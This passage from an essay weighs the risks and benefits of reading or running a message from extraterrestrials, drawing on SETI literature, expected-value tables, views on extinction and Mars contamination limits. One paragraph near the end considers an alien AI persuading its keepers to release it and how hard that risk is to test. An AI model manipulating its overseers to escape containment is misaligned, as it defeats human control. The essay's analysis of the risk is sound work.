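Hippke and Learned add that sending a malicious message would take fewer resources than sending battleships. The energy requirements support this. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a calculation that a one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light would hit with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT. That much energy could run a one-gigawatt transmitter for about 17,000 years. But this makes a message a better weapon only for a civilisation that already wants to attack, and it makes sending an encyclopaedia just as easy for a friendly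 one.

### Would an old civilisation be a kind one?

According to Cooper, Carl Sagan believed that any species able to spend large amounts of energy on interstellar signals must have lived long enough to become peaceful. On this view, aggressive civilisations destroy themselves early, so those that survive have given up aggression.

Cooper himself had criticised this argument in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue with the site's editor, Paul Gilster. A species could live at peace with itself but hate everyone else, or owe its peace to a dictatorship. Cooper also doubted that evolution would make aliens generous to strangers. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, and help others because they may be helped in return, but aliens are not related to us and might wait centuries for a reply.

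Sagan's argument has another gap. Aggression shortens a civilisation's life when it leads to war at home or with neighbours who can retaliate. Sending a harmful program to strangers a thousand light years away puts the sender in little such danger, so early self-destruction wouldn't remove the civilisations that do it. The signal could even come from automatic transmitters that have outlived their makers, as in James Gunn's novel *The Listeners*, which Cooper describes.

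In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) give a more careful reason for optimism. If fast expansion exhausts a civilisation's resources, the civilisations that last will be those that learned to use resources sustainably, and they will have little need of ours. But they note that a civilisation could also expand as fast as its resources permit, and would then probably take Earth's. Even an unselfish civilisation might harm us if, for example, it valued the total number of living things and concluded that the Solar System's matter could support more of them without people.

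They sort their scenarios into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. The harmful list is the longest, but they warn that this does not make harm likely. They don't estimate probabilities, which they consider beyond the scope of their paper, and they expect that anyone who tried would struggle without observations of aliens.

Another reason for calm is that Earth may not be worth attacking. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that anyone who can cross interstellar space can get the same materials from uninhabited systems. This is a good argument against invasion, but it doesn't rule out a harmful broadcast to the whole sky, which requires no decision to attack Earth in particular. Seth Shostak's *Are transmissions to space dangerous?* (2012) argues that restricting our own signals would not hide us from any society able to threaten us, but this leaves open what such a society might send. Shostak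 told Turchin that he knew of the possible danger from listening but didn't regard it as serious.

### What the silence can tell us

The lack of any confirmed signal is the only relevant observation, and it counts most against Turchin's argument, because transmitters built by captured civilisations should be powerful and numerous. Turchin says that natural selection would favour stronger signals, so we might by now see many from different sources, and he acknowledges that we don't.

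Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that hostile messages fill the universe. Suppose they also think astronomers would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding one by now if so, and a one per cent chance of finding any signal if not. Since astronomers have found nothing, that person should lower the 50 per cent to about nine. These inputs are guesses, but finding nothing should certainly lower the probability.

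In 2020, a Breakthrough Listen team announced that fewer than one in 1,600 nearby stars hosts a transmitter somewhat stronger than our best radar. Cooper objected that the telescopes had listened only briefly. They could have missed a beam that sweeps past now and then. Margot's newer, stricter limit also covers only transmitters that his search could have detected.

A clever attacker might also choose a signal that only a civilisation with computers could find. If a message had arrived in 1932, when Karl Jansky was detecting the first radio waves from space, people would have had years to study it before they had a computer to run it on. But if we assume that attackers hide this way, we should expect the same silence as from an empty galaxy, so finding no signals would no longer be evidence against their existence.

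Some of the other premises are testable. Engineers can find out how small a capable AI can be and how fast a spacecraft can go, and better telescopes will show whether strong transmitters are common. But no experiment on Earth can reveal a sender's motives. After a detection, the main evidence of the sender's motives would be the message, and a hostile sender would write it to look friendly.

The silence also makes it less likely that anyone will ever have to decide whether to read a message, but that is a different question from whether a message that has arrived is harmful. The physicist Adrian Kent draws the same distinction for transmissions from Earth in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), arguing that what matters is the chance that aliens who receive our messages will harm us, however unlikely it is that any will receive them. Nobody has the data to calculate the chance that a message we receive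 is harmful, so Hippke and Learned's "very small" and Turchin's "significant" are both judgements.

### What people might gain

The benefits are just as uncertain. Baum and colleagues say the discovery itself would settle whether we are alone. They compare it to the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought but did not radically change politics. A conversation about mathematics and science could bring further benefits. At best, a message might help to end hunger or disease or, as Sagan hoped, explain how other civilisations avoided destroying themselves. Baum and colleagues think alien advice would be less useful for social problems than for physics or chemistry.

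Garrett suggested to Cooper that an alien language model could give us "huge insight into their world". Others hope for an *Encyclopaedia Galactica*, Sagan's name for a library of everything a civilisation knows. In 2020 Cooper called this a fantasy based on an outdated belief in selfless aliens, and cited the writer David Brin, who asked what a civilisation would have left to trade once it had given away all its knowledge. In 2026 Cooper presented the same library as the antidote to paranoia about SETI, though he did not say it was likely to exist.

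Most of these benefits don't require anyone to run alien code. People would know they were not alone as soon as astronomers confirmed the signal, and they could read an encyclopaedia with their own decoder. The receivers can therefore decide on each step separately, comparing its extra benefit with its extra risk. If the encyclopaedia already contains the cure for a disease, the chance of a cure is no reason to start the AI as well.

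### Uncertain does not mean unread

In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) defined the value of sending messages as the chance that aliens detect them, multiplied by the average value of the aliens' response, minus the cost. Nobody knows whether that average is positive or negative. His attempt to prove this with the halting problem fails because undecidability applies to an infinite family of questions, not to a single question like this one. His equation is still useful for a message that has already arrived. The chance of detection drops out, leaving the value of each outcome weighted by its probability.

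If reading a message has a chance *p* of killing all eight billion people, and otherwise saves *B* lives, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*B* − *p* × 8 billion lives. The table gives the results.

| Chance of extinction | If it would save 1 million | If it would save 100 million | If it would save 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −79 million | +19 million | +910 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | +200,000 | +99 million | +999 million |
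| 1 in a million | +992,000 | +100 million | +1 billion |

None of these messages is certain to be safe, yet by this reckoning people should read all but one of them. The possibility of harm is therefore not enough to justify destroying a message. That also requires the premise that no benefit could compensate for any risk of catastrophe, which is what Hippke and Learned mean by "risk averse". Few people live by that premise. Cooper gives the example of crossing the road, which everyone does despite the occasional reckless driver. The comparison is a little too comforting, because we have accident statistics for roads, and a pedestrian's death doesn't kill everyone else.

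The table also leaves out the option of waiting. A commenter on *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for holding off until people understand the risks better, because nobody can undo a discovery. The message in the top row would save 100 million lives. If a 20-year delay reduced that benefit by a fifth but lowered the risk from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the expected gain would rise from 19 million lives to about 72 million. Reading the message now would still be better than destroying it, but waiting would be better than either, provided that nobody else runs it in the meantime.

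### How bad is extinction?

The table treats extinction as the loss of everyone now alive. Many philosophers think the loss would also include the later generations who would never exist. If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the present population.

For a message that would save 100 million people, counting those who would never be born lowers the highest acceptable risk from one in 81 to one in 100 million. Other philosophers reply that nobody is wronged by never having been born, so for them the limit remains one in 81. Better astronomy will not settle this disagreement, even though the disagreement affects the acceptable risk far more than most discoveries about the sender would.

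Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, because a message might also prevent extinction. If it reduced the danger from other causes by one in 1,000, that would outweigh a one in 10,000 risk that the message itself was fatal. In an extreme example from Turchin, humanity has only a one per cent chance of surviving on its own, so a message with an even chance of saving or killing everyone improves its prospects fiftyfold. But if humanity had a 90 per cent chance without help, the same message would lower that chance to 50 per cent.

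If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a one in a trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A one in a quadrillion chance means a loss a thousand times smaller, and nobody can tell the two probabilities apart when they depend on an alien's intentions. By the same reasoning, destroying the message could also be a fatal mistake, because there is some tiny chance that it contains the one warning that would save humanity.

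One response is to ignore risks below some limit. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of one in 10,000, because that is roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, and such men don't worry about dying that soon. But many negligible risks can add up to a large one. If a thousand groups each run a program with a one in 20,000 chance of disaster, every group is below Buffon's limit, but the total risk is nearly five per cent. Such a limit therefore makes sense only if it applies to the total risk.

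### The one-in-a-million rule for Mars

People who plan to bring rocks back from Mars face a similar problem, since nobody knows whether Mars has life or whether it would be harmful. They set a limit on the probability of contamination instead of demanding certainty. A guideline from the late 1990s required the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle at least 0.2 micrometres across to be less than one in a million. The European Space Agency later asked the European Science Foundation to review that guideline. A conference paper on the review, *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination*, explains that planners have to be cautious because nobody can evaluate the threat "properly and confidently".

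In the resulting report, *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), the Foundation kept the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a release but lowered the particle size limit to 0.01 micrometres, which is smaller than most viruses. If engineers can't meet that size limit without making a release more likely overall, a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres may be tolerable. A European Science Foundation (2026) text prepared for COSPAR, the international committee that publishes guidelines on planetary contamination, applies the same figures to the first 100 years after launch from Mars. COSPAR's guidelines do not bind governments by themselves.

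The rule limits the chance of a *release* and includes no estimate of the chance of harm. Engineers can work on preventing a release without knowing how likely harm is. They test seals, drop capsules and calculate how often each barrier will fail. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail once in a million times.

Such a limit could perhaps be set for some of the equipment that handles a message. Engineers can measure how often memory chips corrupt a bit, and they can have several teams write the same decoder and compare the results. They should not multiply the decoders' failure rates, though. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

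It is much harder to estimate the chance that an AI will persuade its keepers to release it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they would do so less than once in a million attempts would take about three million trials without a release. People could run trials with AIs built on Earth, but the results would be weak evidence about a more persuasive AI from elsewhere. If the text itself is harmful, there is no barrier left to test, because reading it releases the harm.

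A single risk limit for all messages would therefore be mostly guesswork. Receivers could set a limit for displaying pictures with a decoder they had proved sound, but nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as one in a million for running an AI sent in a message.

### What Earth should send

Receivers elsewhere would have the same doubts about us, so Hippke and Learned would send an encyclopaedia but no code. Baum and colleagues are more cautious and would begin with simple mathematics, leaving out details of human biology that might help someone design a weapon. The two recommendations conflict, since any good encyclopaedia describes the human body.

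Leaving out code can make a message take much longer to send. At 100,000 bits a second, McConnell's picture of the Earth takes 36 minutes to send in full but only about half a minute compressed, and he wants to send the unpacking procedure as a program. A sender could still compress the picture without including code by describing the procedure in words or examples, if the recipients could follow them.

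The advice would be more valuable if other civilisations reached the same conclusion. Suppose that one sender in a hundred is hostile and that all hostile senders use code. If half of the friendly senders also use it, a message containing code has about a two per cent chance of being hostile. If only one friendly sender in a thousand does, the chance is 91 per cent, and receivers would have a good reason not to run the program. But a hostile sender could also avoid code and send the blueprint of a weapon as plain pictures.
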